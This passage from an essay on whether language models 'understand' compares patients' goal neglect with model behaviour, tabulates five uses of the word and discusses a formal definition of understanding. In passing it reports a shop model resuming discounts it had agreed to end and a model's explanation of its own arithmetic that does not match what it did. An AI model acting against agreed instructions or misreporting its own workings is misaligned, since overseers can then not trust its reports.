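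John Duncan and colleagues (1996) found a milder form of this, which they called *goal neglect*. People watched pairs of characters on a screen and read out the letters on one side. A plus or minus sign then showed which side to read next. Many patients with frontal damage ignored the sign, though they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. Some healthy people who scored low on a reasoning test did the same.

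We would naturally say that these patients understood the instruction but didn't act on it. So even people who can state a rule may fail to follow it. But the patients had suffered an injury, and their doctors noticed the combination because it was so unusual. The parallel undermines the claim that only machines show this pattern. It doesn't show that the pattern has the same cause in both, and it gives no reason to expect stating a rule and following it to go together in models as often as they do in healthy people.

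### Five uses of "understand"

The table lists five things people may mean when they say that someone understands. The middle column gives a criterion for each, in Wittgenstein's sense.

| Use | What counts in people | Evidence for models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an order | Doing what the speaker asked, or seeing that it can't be done | In 2025, Anthropic's shop model found the chocolate milk but resumed discounts it had agreed to end; seven models failed 40% of requests to write an example |
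| Explaining | Giving an explanation that would help someone else | 94% of definitions correct in the 2025 study; in 2026, newer models rejected many official definitions |
| Applying to new cases | Going on correctly with examples one hasn't met | About 28% of examples misjudged in the 2025 study; in 2026, one mechanism found to serve for sums, months and hours |
| Saying what one meant | An answer that fits what one would have said at the time and what one does next | No direct test; in 2025, o3-mini nearly always recognised its own examples, while GPT-4o often didn't |
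| Experiencing a word's meaning | Saying that "March" feels different as an order and as a month; choosing words by such feelings | No accepted test, since a model could learn such remarks from what people have written |

David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "understand", two people can still disagree about whether a model that defines slant rhyme correctly will write one when asked, until they try it. The same goes for the doctor's questions about the diagnosis. This suggests that the dispute over whether models understand is not merely verbal, even though each side can choose its own row.

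If two people agreed about every row and still disagreed about whether the model "really" understands, their remaining dispute might well be only about the word. It might also be about something the word suggests to them, such as whether the model deserves blame for a mistake, and they could then discuss that directly. Millière and Buckner note that authors in different fields use "understanding" differently, and that people who don't say which use they mean risk talking past one another. People can still ask whether a model understands, but they should say which use they have in mind.

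A family of uses doesn't let anything count, either. A door that opens when someone approaches satisfies none of the criteria in the table, however natural it is to say that the door knows when to open. Each criterion can also be made strict, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, show for question-answering. They define a subject by a set of questions *q* and give each answer a score *S* between 0 and 1, where 0 is a ridiculous answer. A system understands the subject if and only if

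$$\mathbb{E}[S] \geq PG \quad \text{and} \quad P(S = 0) \leq RID.$$

*PG* is a pass mark, such as 0.7, and *RID* is a very small number, such as 0.001. The system may therefore fairly often answer wrongly or answer "I don't know", but it must almost never give an absurd answer.

This definition ignores what is inside the system, but it is still hard to satisfy. Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that the models of 2024 satisfied it only for narrow subjects such as capital cities. It is also hard to check, because to be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in a thousand is ridiculous, an examiner would need to ask about 3,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose asking for explanations to reduce this number, since a good explanation of one answer shows how the system would answer many similar questions. But this works only if the explanation describes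 what the system does, and Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't. An examiner who accepted that explanation would have assumed that Claude could do thousands of longer sums that it might get wrong.

For the same reason, a yes on one row of the table doesn't settle the others. In people, we can infer one ability from another because we have long experience of how their abilities go together. We have much less experience with models, and some of it counts against making the same inference. How abilities go together may also differ between models, since o3-mini recognised its own examples far better than GPT-4o did.

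The last row raises the question of consciousness, because a word can't feel like anything to a being that feels nothing. The other four rows don't settle that question. A meaning-blind person could meet the criteria for all of them and still lack the experience of meaning. His case shows only that those criteria don't include the experience, not that something without any consciousness could meet them, because he is conscious in other ways. An experience of meaning in a model wouldn't settle the other rows either, since people often feel vividly that they understand something just before they get it wrong. A being can also fail every test in the table and still be conscious. A newborn baby understands no words, but almost nobody doubts that it can be in pain.
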